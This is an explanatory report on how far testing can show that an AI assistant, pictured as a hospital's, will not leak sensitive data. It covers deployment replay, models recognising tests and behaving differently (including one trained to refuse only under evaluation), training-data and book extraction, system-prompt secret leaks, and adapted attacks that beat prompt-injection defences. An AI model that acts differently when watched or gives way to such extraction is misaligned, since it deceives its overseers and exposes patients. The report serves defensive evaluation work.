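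They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across three model launches, there were 13 cases in which both this method and replay could make a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7, which is about chance. Hard prompts seem to be a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use, although they are good at provoking them.

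The other method simply assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the four models, replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It did better where a good forecast matters most, winning in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

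| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast from replay | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues finalised these forecasts after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 but before they looked at the actual rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across all the launches was a factor of 1.5.

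The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have been about 3 times too low. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors mostly remained, because they came from differences between the test software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's engineers can probably fix much of this, but a hospital could easily make the same kind of mistake, for example by running its tests with an older version of its record search.

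The method still cannot reliably detect rare behaviour. To look for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the team used about 700,000 conversations and assumed that its search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. Allowing for chance, the lowest rate it could detect was about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. For the method in general, OpenAI puts this limit at one in 200,000 messages. A hospital assistant that leaked slightly less often than that could still leak about five times a month if each conversation had one reply, and more often if conversations were longer.

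The main experiments also excluded business accounts (ChatGPT Enterprise), traffic from other companies' software (through the API), the coding tool Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. The hospital would probably build its assistant on the API, and patient records are likely to be in attached files and connected systems. The accuracy figures come from consumer chats and may not hold for these uses.

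Replay is harder when the model uses tools. Letting the new model query the live records database during a test may itself cause a leak, but blocking access leaves out the main source of sensitive data. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the second model had none of these aids.

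If a hospital wanted to test for leaks by replaying old conversations, removing names and diagnoses would protect patients but also remove the data whose disclosure the test is supposed to detect. The hospital would have to substitute invented details and put the same ones in a test copy of the database. Before the first launch, it would also have no old conversations to replay. When OpenAI's researchers tried 100,000 public chats from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A trial with a small group of staff would probably give the hospital conversations closer to real use.

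Replays also go out of date. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to its instructions during that time may explain some of this. The hospital would do best to replay recent conversations and to do so again after each update.

### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can pass every test and still leak sensitive data in real use. For example, if the developer fills the test database with patients called "Test Patient 1" to "Test Patient 50", the assistant may refuse to reveal anything about them but could behave differently with realistic names.

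Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from each group of standard tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones, so replays were almost indistinguishable from real use by this measure.

GPT-5.2 could recognise tests when asked, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned them unprompted. Williams and colleagues ran it on two groups of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Its reasoning mentioned being in such an evaluation in 26.8% of samples from one group and 1.2% from the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

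None of these figures shows that GPT-5.2 would have leaked more if it had not suspected a test. A model may notice the signs of a test and give the answer it would have given anyway. The test results look the same whether or not suspecting a test changed the answer.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned this problem into a theorem, which has three assumptions:

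- The tester observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
- Models can adjust their behaviour to signals that are correlated with being tested.
- There are at least two possible models that behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test confined to those interactions can tell the two models apart. If two models give every answer with the same probability in every tested interaction, each possible set of test results is as likely from one model as from the other, so no rule based on the results can distinguish them, however often the tests are repeated.

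The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, that two such models exist. It therefore has practical force only if a real language model could be the one that misbehaves outside the test. To show that one could, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. It learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a label meaning "comply" when told that it was in normal use. With new user prompts and the instructions from training, it chose the intended label every time.

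With reworded instructions, the model chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two thirds of cases it produced no valid label, and it almost never switched to "comply". It had learned to react to particular phrases rather than to recognise tests in general. The demonstration shows that ordinary training can produce a model that switches its behaviour, but not that such models arise by accident or are hard to catch. A tester who varied the wording of the instructions would have noticed this one almost immediately.

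A simulation in the same paper shows how large a difference tests can hide. Two simple programs had to cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. In the tests, guardrails always marked the safe path. The first program stayed on the safe path with or without guardrails, while the second took a risky shortcut when they were missing. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, so the dangerous program looked slightly safer. In another environment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

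The theorem does not require an intent to deceive, and the second program had none. A model that has merely picked up a habit from the format of its tests is as hard to detect as one that hides its behaviour on purpose. Santos-Grueiro claims that a pass only places a model in a group that would all have passed, some of which may misbehave in use. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that behavioural tests are useless or that a model that passes them is probably deceptive.

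### What a pass is worth if the model may recognise the test

A pass is weak evidence if an unsafe model would probably also have passed, as the likelihood ratio showed. Recognition puts a ceiling on that ratio. Let a be the probability that an unsafe model would recognise the test and avoid leaking throughout it. If it doesn't recognise the test, it leaks at its usual rate u and passes n tests with probability (1 − u)^n. The likelihood ratio for a clean run is then

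1 / [a + (1 − a)(1 − u)^n].

Without recognition, 10,000 clean conversations favour a safe assistant over one that leaks once in 1,000 conversations by a factor of about 22,000. If a is only 5%, the factor falls to 20. More tests of the same kind can't raise it above 20, because the second term in the brackets is already close to zero and the first doesn't depend on n. To get stronger evidence, the developer has to make the test harder to recognise.

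Realistic replay does this, and another of Santos-Grueiro's results helps to explain why it should work. A model can behave differently in tests and in use only to the extent that its inputs differ between them. If the input carries I nats (natural units) of information about whether the model is being tested, the probability of any kind of output, including a leak, can differ between test and use by at most √(2I).

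For rare leaks, however, this guarantee requires an extremely good replay. Even with a very faint signal of I = 0.0002, the leak rate in use could be 2 percentage points higher than in the test, or 20,000 extra leaks a month for the hospital. Limiting the difference to one in 10,000 conversations would require a value of I below about five billionths. Even the small gap between 5.38% and 5.12% in OpenAI's experiment implies more information than that. The formula gives only the largest possible difference, and the real one may be far smaller. But no existing measurement of evaluation awareness is precise enough to rule out a difference that would matter to the hospital.

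The developer can also check directly whether a test is too easy to recognise, by building a version of the assistant that leaks only when it detects no signs of a test. If this version does not leak during the test, the test is too easy to recognise.

Passing a replay test is therefore better evidence about ordinary conversations and common leaks, and a hospital that can use replay should prefer it to invented prompts for estimating how often the assistant leaks. OpenAI calls the method a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement. The people who wrote the replayed messages were talking to an earlier model, and most were not trying to extract anyone's data. An attacker talking to the new assistant can adapt to its replies, as discussed in "Inputs chosen by people trying to obtain the data".

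## Inputs chosen by people trying to obtain the data

A leak rate is an average over everything that users type, and most of the hospital's users will never try to obtain another patient's record. A few might, such as an abusive ex-partner or a criminal who sells medical data. They can try different requests until the assistant leaks a record, then reuse whatever worked as often as they like.

### Average and worst-case risk

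Let D(x) be the probability that a user sends prompt x, and p(x) its elicitation probability. Then

leak rate = the sum, over all prompts x, of D(x) × p(x).

A prompt that ordinary users almost never send adds almost nothing to this sum, even if it causes a leak every time. The risk from an attacker depends on the highest p(x) they can find with the time, money and attempts they have, no matter how rarely ordinary users send that prompt.

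Suppose one unusual phrase makes the hospital assistant reveal any patient's record, and ordinary users type it once in ten million conversations. It would cause a leak every ten months on average, and a test of 10,000 conversations would have a 0.1% chance of including it. If an attacker finds the phrase and uses it to request 5,000 records in a month, the hospital has 5,000 leaks that month, even though a test that found no leaks supported a monthly limit of 300. That limit holds only while the assistant receives prompts from the same distribution as the test, and the attacker has changed that distribution.

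Persistence alone can be enough. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining the data, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 100 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Real attempts are not fully independent. Repeating an identical request at temperature 0 gains little, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can have a higher chance of success than this. If a hospital allowed each user only 20 attempts, the chance per user would drop to 2%, but attackers can open more accounts or tell each other what works.

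The forecasting method described earlier doesn't cover this risk either, because attackers can write prompts that the tested distribution would practically never produce. "What can be proved about a model's outputs" discusses the mathematical question of whether every model must have some prompt that triggers a leak. Researchers have often tried to find such prompts, so the question of whether people can find them in practice is easier to answer.

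### The ChatGPT extraction

The best-known case concerns GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of its training text the model could be made to reproduce.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of memorisation. A passage is extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it word for word. It is discoverable if the model completes the passage when given its real opening. A developer who has the training data can test for discoverable memorisation automatically by feeding in openings and checking what follows. Testing for extractable memorisation requires searching for prompts, so the test reveals only the memorisation that the search found.

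Discoverable and extractable memorisation overlap only partly. Nasr and colleagues tested 16,647 passages on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data, and found that 5,010 were discoverable and 2,417 were extractable. The test for discoverable memorisation missed 618 of the extractable passages, or about a quarter.

ChatGPT at first seemed to reveal very little. Nasr and colleagues used an established method, prompting it with random snippets of web text until it had produced 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT appeared about 50 times more private than earlier models. But the size of the gap depends on which model ChatGPT is compared with. The rate was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closely related model without the training for conversation, but only 0.031% for OPT, a small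 model.

The team then found a new kind of prompt that made ChatGPT output training data 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained real personal details the model had memorised, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

To confirm that a passage was real, the researchers searched for it in nine terabytes of text collected mostly from the web. When they checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 copies, only 70 of which the automatic search had caught. The confirmed passages were therefore already public. If a hospital model trained on case notes leaked text, that text would be private, and an outside researcher could not confirm that it was genuine.

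Nasr and colleagues then checked whether the standard test would have found these passages. They prompted ChatGPT with the openings of the 1,000 longest passages it had reproduced. It completed only 3.5% exactly and another 4% almost exactly, while the Instruct model completed 75% exactly. A tester who already knew which passages to try would still have missed over 90% of them, though all were certainly in ChatGPT's weights. The researchers think the low rate is probably due to alignment, the training that makes a model behave as a helpful assistant and refuse some requests, which changed how the model responded to ordinary prompts but left the memorised text in place.

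About 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and the researchers guessed that people had spent more than a billion hours with it. As far as they knew, nobody had noticed how readily it could output training data. Several people came across the same odd behaviour in August 2023 but did not realise that the text was real. So much use without a recognised leak would normally support a very low limit on the leak rate. But nobody was comparing ChatGPT's answers with its training data, and ordinary users had little reason to send the prompt that worked.

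The team told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. When they announced the result, they distinguished the exploit, which was their particular prompt, from the underlying vulnerability. The model had memorised training text, and some inputs could push it out of its usual chat behaviour. A developer could block the prompt with a simple filter, but other exploits could still use the same vulnerability. Similarly, if the hospital's red team finds a phrase that reveals patients' records, the developer can block that phrase, but the assistant can still open any record for any user.

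*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, supports this distinction. It reports that the original exploit no longer worked but that the general problem remained. It raises the count of passages recovered for $200 to 27,171. The researchers also used the service that lets customers train the model further, and this produced training text in more than 23% of attempts. Their prompts were much less productive on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, recovering 23 passages for $113.

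*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) found that more recent models were still vulnerable to further training. After such training, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the added training text. The effect was much smaller when the added text was synthetic. Patients can't retrain the hospital's assistant, but its developer might, to improve the style of its letters. Tests run before the retraining would then be poor evidence of what the new version reveals.

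### Books from four production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more if it did. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent up to 10,000 automatically altered versions of the request until one succeeded. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

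| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The attempts on Claude and GPT-4.1 produced one success in 5,179, which suggests a success rate of very roughly 0.02% per attempt. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 1,000 attempts would have had an 82% chance of seeing only refusals.

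The researchers tried to recover thirteen books, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude reproduced at least 94% of each of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*, but none of the models would continue *The Duchess War*, a historical romance. As a control, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. No model could continue it, which supports the view that the recovered text had been memorised.

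Ahmed and colleagues do not treat recovering little of a book's text as evidence that a model hasn't memorised it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter, but they recovered more by starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals. The model sometimes granted a request it had earlier refused. They therefore call their figures a loose lower bound on memorisation. They also do not rank the models, because they used different settings for each and mostly report the run that recovered the most.

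These percentages are weak evidence of how much of a patient's record a model would reproduce. Popular novels appear many times in web text, and models are much more likely to reproduce text that appeared repeatedly in training. A case note that appeared once would probably be harder to recover. But far less text is enough to cause harm, since a single line can reveal a diagnosis.

### Secrets in developers' instructions

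Attackers can also try to obtain sensitive data in the model's context. Developers often give a model instructions at the start of every conversation, called the system prompt, and some include passwords or other secrets in them. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested whether models keep such secrets. The study used 363 models listed on 6 October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Each model received a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code.

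The agent got 296 models to reveal the code, which is 82% of the total and 86% of those it could test. Another 50 did not reveal it, and the agent could not test the remaining 17, for example because they handled only audio.

The agent also obtained the code from four models released after the list was fixed, bringing the total to 300 leaks. Of these, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. This doesn't show that French works better than other languages, because the agent tried French first and stopped testing each model once it leaked. The models that leaked most easily may therefore have been counted under French when another language would have worked too. Nobody repeated the successful French requests in English to see whether the language made a difference.

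The order of the attempts also shows how much a clean result depends on when the tester stops.

| Stage | Models that first leaked | Models still not leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared techniques | 234 | 112 |
| Techniques from published research | 2 | 110 |
| Agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 | 51 |
| Researcher steering the agent | 1 | 50 |

If the study had ended after the prepared techniques, it would have recorded no leaks from 112 models, more than half of which leaked later. The last stage produced only one more leak in about 2,700 conversations. That could mean the remaining models are much more secure, or that this agent and researcher had run out of new approaches.

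Zoppi Serpa and colleagues call a model's failure to leak one-way evidence. It shows that the model withstood techniques that worked on many other models, but different techniques might still succeed. Their detector also counted only exact copies of the whole code. One of the 50 models, MiMo v2.6 Pro, therefore stayed in the group that had not leaked, although its behaviour might let an attacker work out the code indirectly.

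A leak is limited evidence too, because it shows that a model revealed the code at least once but not how often it would do so. The code was also a meaningless random string, and a model might be less likely to reveal a medical record.

A model might also guard a medical record less carefully than a secret code. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among the 50 models that kept the code secret. Yet agents running on these two models often leaked protected facts in the workplace benchmark described in "What counts as revealing sensitive data", even though nobody was attacking them. Those tasks required the agent to judge who was entitled to each fact, whereas the code came with an explicit order to protect it. A hospital therefore can't infer from an assistant's success at keeping a code secret that it will recognise which patient details are confidential.

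### Defences that failed against adapted attacks

Developers often test their defences against a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from getting round a model's refusals. Others dealt with instructions hidden in documents (see "Access controls that keep data out of the model's reach").

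Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Against most of them, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defences were of several kinds:

- Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the text the model receives so that it keeps to the user's task. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adapted ones more than 95%.
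- MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of attacks. The success rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- PIGuard is a separate model that screens inputs for attacks. It held up better than three similar filters, but 71% of the adapted attacks still succeeded.
- MELON runs the model a second time to check whether its actions came from a hidden instruction. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% with full knowledge.

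The fixed tests were weak evidence because a poor defence could easily pass them. Developers had sometimes also used known attacks to build the defence, so a good score on similar attacks was even less informative.

Even the adapted attacks missed weaknesses when a program did all the searching. In an online competition the team ran, more than 500 participants collectively broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. A developer who had relied only on the automated search would have recorded the other 31% as secure.

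These results don't show how likely a hospital's defences are to fail in ordinary use. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some experiments they could see a filter's confidence score. The study tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure the effort required. Many people who try to misuse the assistant will give up sooner. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they hold that no experiment can prove a defence robust. An evaluation can at most show that determined attempts to break it failed.

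### Whether stronger red-teaming closes the gap

These cases could be blamed on poor earlier testing, and more thorough testing before launch would certainly help. Developers could use adapted attacks, hire experts, and run AI agents for weeks. In the system-prompt audit, an agent working alone found leaks in 59 models in an afternoon, so a thorough search no longer needs a large team. The 50 models that did not reveal the code included many of the newest from the leading companies, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it. The audit doesn't show why, but the pattern suggests that companies have made this kind of attack harder. For the hospital, a model that resists thousands of determined attempts is a much better choice than one that fails on the first.

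It is hard for testers to know when their search for attacks is complete. They can sample ordinary conversations from a prompt distribution, but no comparable distribution of attacks includes methods nobody has thought of yet. If a red team tries 3,000 attacks without success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate of further attacks of the same kind. It gives no bound for new kinds of attack, and ChatGPT's flaw was discovered only when someone tried a new kind.

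A red team that finds leaks can estimate how incomplete its search is. The Good–Turing method, which Nasr and colleagues used on memorised passages, estimates the chance that the next success will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of successes. Suppose the hospital's red team obtains records 40 times by 20 different routes, and 12 of those routes worked only once. The chance that the next success will come by a new route is then about 12/40, or 30%. This estimate assumes that the team keeps searching in the same way. Nasr and colleagues also found that projections based on this method were too low when they had little data. With GPT-Neo 6B, they needed about 500 million extracted examples before the projection settled. If the team has had no successes, it cannot use this method.

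A search that finds no leaks also goes out of date. GPT-5 did not reveal the code in the audit, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all leaked it. The hospital would have to repeat the red-teaming whenever its supplier changed the model or someone published a new kind of attack.

Attackers can use the same AI agents as the red team, and they have more time. The red team has to stop so that the hospital can launch the assistant, but people with access to it can keep looking for ways to extract the data for as long as it is in service. If one of them finds a method that works and posts it online, others can use it without having to search for one themselves.

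## What can be proved about a model's outputs

Tests can't establish that no prompt will make the assistant leak, but a mathematical proof might, because it can cover infinitely many cases at once. Researchers have proved that developers cannot keep some promises about a model's outputs and can keep others exactly, so whether the hospital can keep its promise depends largely on how the promise is worded.

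### Whether a model can output anything

Under common sampling settings, there are some texts a language model cannot output. People sometimes argue that a model can output anything and so can leak anything. That is nearly true of the raw model, which gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small.

At each step, top-k sampling gives a probability of zero to every token except the k most likely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this setting with k = 40 to measure how likely models were to continue a book word for word. If any token of the passage ranked 41st or lower at its step, the model could not produce the passage from that prompt, however often anyone tried. Temperature 0 has the same effect as k = 1, so every answer except one has a probability of zero.

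When top-k sampling gives a text zero probability, that zero applies only to that exact text, prompt and setting. Suppose a user asks about a neighbour, and "HIV" is the 60th most likely first word of the answer. With k = 40, the assistant can't begin with "HIV", but it might begin with "His records show" and reach "HIV" a few words later, where it ranks much higher. A different question could also raise the word's rank.

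An output that never appears at temperature 0 may still be likely at other settings. If the first word has a 51% chance of being "I" and a 49% chance of being "HIV" at temperature 1, the assistant starts with "HIV" about half the time at that setting but never at temperature 0. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that testing at temperature 0 can miss memorised passages that have a very high probability.

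An output can be possible but so unlikely that it never occurs. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared the probabilities of book passages with those of similar text that the model could not have seen in training. For Llama 3.1 70B and some books, a probability of only about 10⁻²⁷ was enough to identify a 50-token passage as memorised. At a million attempts a month, the passage would appear on average once in 10²¹ months. A leak that unlikely doesn't matter in practice, unless someone finds a prompt that raises the probability.

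### Whether some prompt must cause a leak

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, such a prompt always exists. They treat the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one:

P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good,

where α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt.

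A prompt changes the weight of each component. Suppose the bad component, which gives out patients' details, starts with a weight of one in a million. An attacker writes sentences that are each ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one, so each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by ten. After six sentences the odds are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad component, so the model continues almost exactly as that component would.

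In general, the attacker needs a prompt of no more than about

[ln(1/α) + ln(1/g) + ln 4] / β

sentences. Here β measures how strongly an average sentence from the bad component favours that component over the good one, and g is the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1. With α at one in a million, a tenfold ratio per sentence (β = ln 10) and a gap of 0.01, the formula gives nine sentences. Since the length depends on the logarithm of α, training that makes the bad component 1,000 times rarer adds only three sentences.

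The theorem relies on four assumptions, some more realistic than others:

- **The bad component has a weight above zero.** This is plausible for behaviour that was common in the training text, because alignment training usually makes such behaviour rarer without removing it. However, the theorem also requires the component to behave badly on average after every possible prompt, which is a much stronger condition.
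- **The two components stay distinguishable.** They must keep differing by at least β per sentence, however long the prompt becomes. If the difference fades, the attacker may need a much longer prompt, or the proof may fail.
- **Nothing but the prompt affects the model.** The proof covers models with fixed weights. It doesn't cover methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it writes. It does cover a developer who samples n answers and picks the best-behaved one, which adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt.
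- **The attacker can write a long enough prompt.** A strict length limit could prevent the attack, but the estimated lengths are only a few sentences.

Nobody can separate a real model into these components, so Wolf and colleagues used a substitute, a copy of Llama 2 13B (a chat model from 2023) that they had trained to behave disagreeably. They gave the original model text that the copy had written, and it began to behave disagreeably after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicted. When standard instructions to behave well came before the text, the change took about one sentence longer. The measured β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without alignment training. From this, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

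The experiments dealt with attitudes such as agreeableness, not private data. A prompt might get the hospital assistant to answer any question, but the assistant can only guess at a diagnosis it has no access to. The theorem also doesn't show that every model has a prompt that causes a leak, because a program that gives the same refusal to every question has no bad component to bring out. For a useful assistant, the theorem is a reason to doubt that training that makes leaks rarer will ever make them impossible.

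### Whether a perfect filter can exist

The developer could leave the model unchanged and add a filter that checks each answer and blocks the forbidden ones. An exact filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every other one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can output any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule defining forbidden outputs is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the text breaks the rule.

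One half of the proof is simple. If such an algorithm exists, the developer can use it as the filter. The other half shows how to turn an exact filter into such an algorithm:

1. Take any text w.
2. Run the model on every prompt with every possible sequence of random choices, in a fixed order, until it outputs w. This search always ends, because the model can output any text.
3. Give the filter w and the prompt that produced it.
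4. If the filter blocks w, the rule forbids it. If the filter passes w, the rule permits it.

If no algorithm can decide the rule, no filter can be exact. Every filter must make infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, adding a correction for each would make it exact.

The rule "never output record number 4471-9023" is decidable, because a program can search each complete answer for the number. Blocking every answer that contains it guarantees that the rule holds for any prompt, sampling setting or attacker, provided that all answers pass through the filter and the program has no bugs. The guarantee covers only that exact string, so an answer that spells out the number in words would pass. The developer can add more strings to the filter, but each one blocks only the form it matches.

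A similar filter can work while the model is writing. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a method that checks every proposed token. If a token would complete a sequence of a set length that appears in the training data, the method sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to choose another. This guarantees that the model never copies a sequence of that length from the training data, but it doesn't guarantee privacy, because the model can still reveal a fact such as a diagnosis in different words.

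Some rules about what an output does are undecidable. Suppose a user asks the assistant for a program that prints the neighbour's diagnosis, and the hospital forbids all such programs. For any program X, a programmer can write a second program that runs X without printing anything and then, if X finishes, prints the diagnosis. The second program breaks the rule if and only if X finishes. A filter that always applied the rule correctly could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

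The theorem doesn't settle whether a filter could enforce a rule such as "write nothing from which the neighbour could infer the diagnosis". The hospital would first have to turn the rule into a precise set of forbidden texts, and that set would depend on what the neighbour already knows. Amer and colleagues prove that rules about an output's effect on its recipient are undecidable for an idealised recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They stress that this is not a theorem about human persuasion.

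In practice, the hospital can work around the theorem. Its assistant stops at a maximum length, so it has only finitely many possible outputs, and an exact filter exists in principle, if only as an enormous list of forbidden texts. Amer and colleagues show that no algorithm can produce the right filter for every possible length limit, but this doesn't rule out building one for a particular limit. The hospital could also accept a filter that blocks more than necessary. For example, banning all computer code would block every program that prints a diagnosis, and the assistant doesn't need to write code to answer questions about appointments and medication.

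The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, because a filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts that hardly ever occur. For any fixed distribution of outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for any chosen share of the probability below 100%, such as 99.9999%. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one at most once in a million answers on average. Such a filter exists for every rule, but no general method can construct it if the rule is undecidable. The error rate of a real filter therefore has to be measured.

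A low average error rate doesn't protect against attackers. If the hospital's model handles a million conversations a month, one in 10,000 is an attack, and 10% of attacks get a forbidden answer past the filter, the hospital will average ten leaks a month, even if the filter never fails in ordinary conversations.

Amer and colleagues compare their theorem with two related results. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) had already used a similar argument to show that no algorithm can exactly censor outputs that describe programs. They also showed that a length limit doesn't make censorship work if the recipient can decode disguised text, and that attackers can combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one. Ball and colleagues (2026) showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there may be no efficient filter even where an exact one exists. With a length limit, the theorem on undecidable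 rules may therefore no longer apply, but the hospital may still have no filter fast enough to use.

Exact enforcement is often easier when the rule concerns actions instead of text. A program that can inspect every action another program is about to take, and block it, can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions. "Access controls that keep data out of the model's reach" covers such rules.

### Certain bounds for a single prompt

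Even without a filter, a developer can prove limits on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt breaks a rule. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that calculates these limits. They are certain, unlike the 95% confidence limits from repeated sampling.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers. One pass through the model gives the probability of every token that could follow a partial answer. BEAVER always extends the most likely unfinished answer next, and when an answer is complete, a detector judges it. Suppose a user asks the hospital assistant about a neighbour, and each phrase below counts as a single token:

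1. The first pass shows that the answer begins with "I" with a probability of 0.90, with "He" with a probability of 0.08, and with something else with a probability of 0.02.
2. Extending "I" gives the complete answer "I can't share that" with a total probability of 0.85, and other continuations with 0.05. The detector finds no leak in the complete answer.
3. Extending "He" gives "He has HIV" with a total probability of 0.06, and other continuations with 0.02. The detector marks the complete answer as a leak.

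BEAVER has now confirmed clean answers with a total probability of 0.85 and leaks with a total probability of 0.06, leaving 0.09 unresolved. The probability of a leak is therefore between 6%, if none of the unresolved answers leak, and 15%, if all of them do. Further passes can only narrow this range, so the developer can stop at any time and still have valid limits. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no other method of this kind can resolve all partial answers above a chosen probability in fewer passes.

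The experiments covered five open models with between 4 and 70 billion weights and three tasks, which were revealing email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. A prompt counted as risky if the model broke the rule more than 10% of the time. The comparison method samples complete answers and adds up the probabilities of the different ones it finds. The table shows the results for toxic text.

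| Model | Prompts BEAVER left undecided | Prompts sampling left undecided | BEAVER's average limits on the probability of a toxic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 104 | 158 | 9–32% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 248 | 68–97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 268 | 61–100% |
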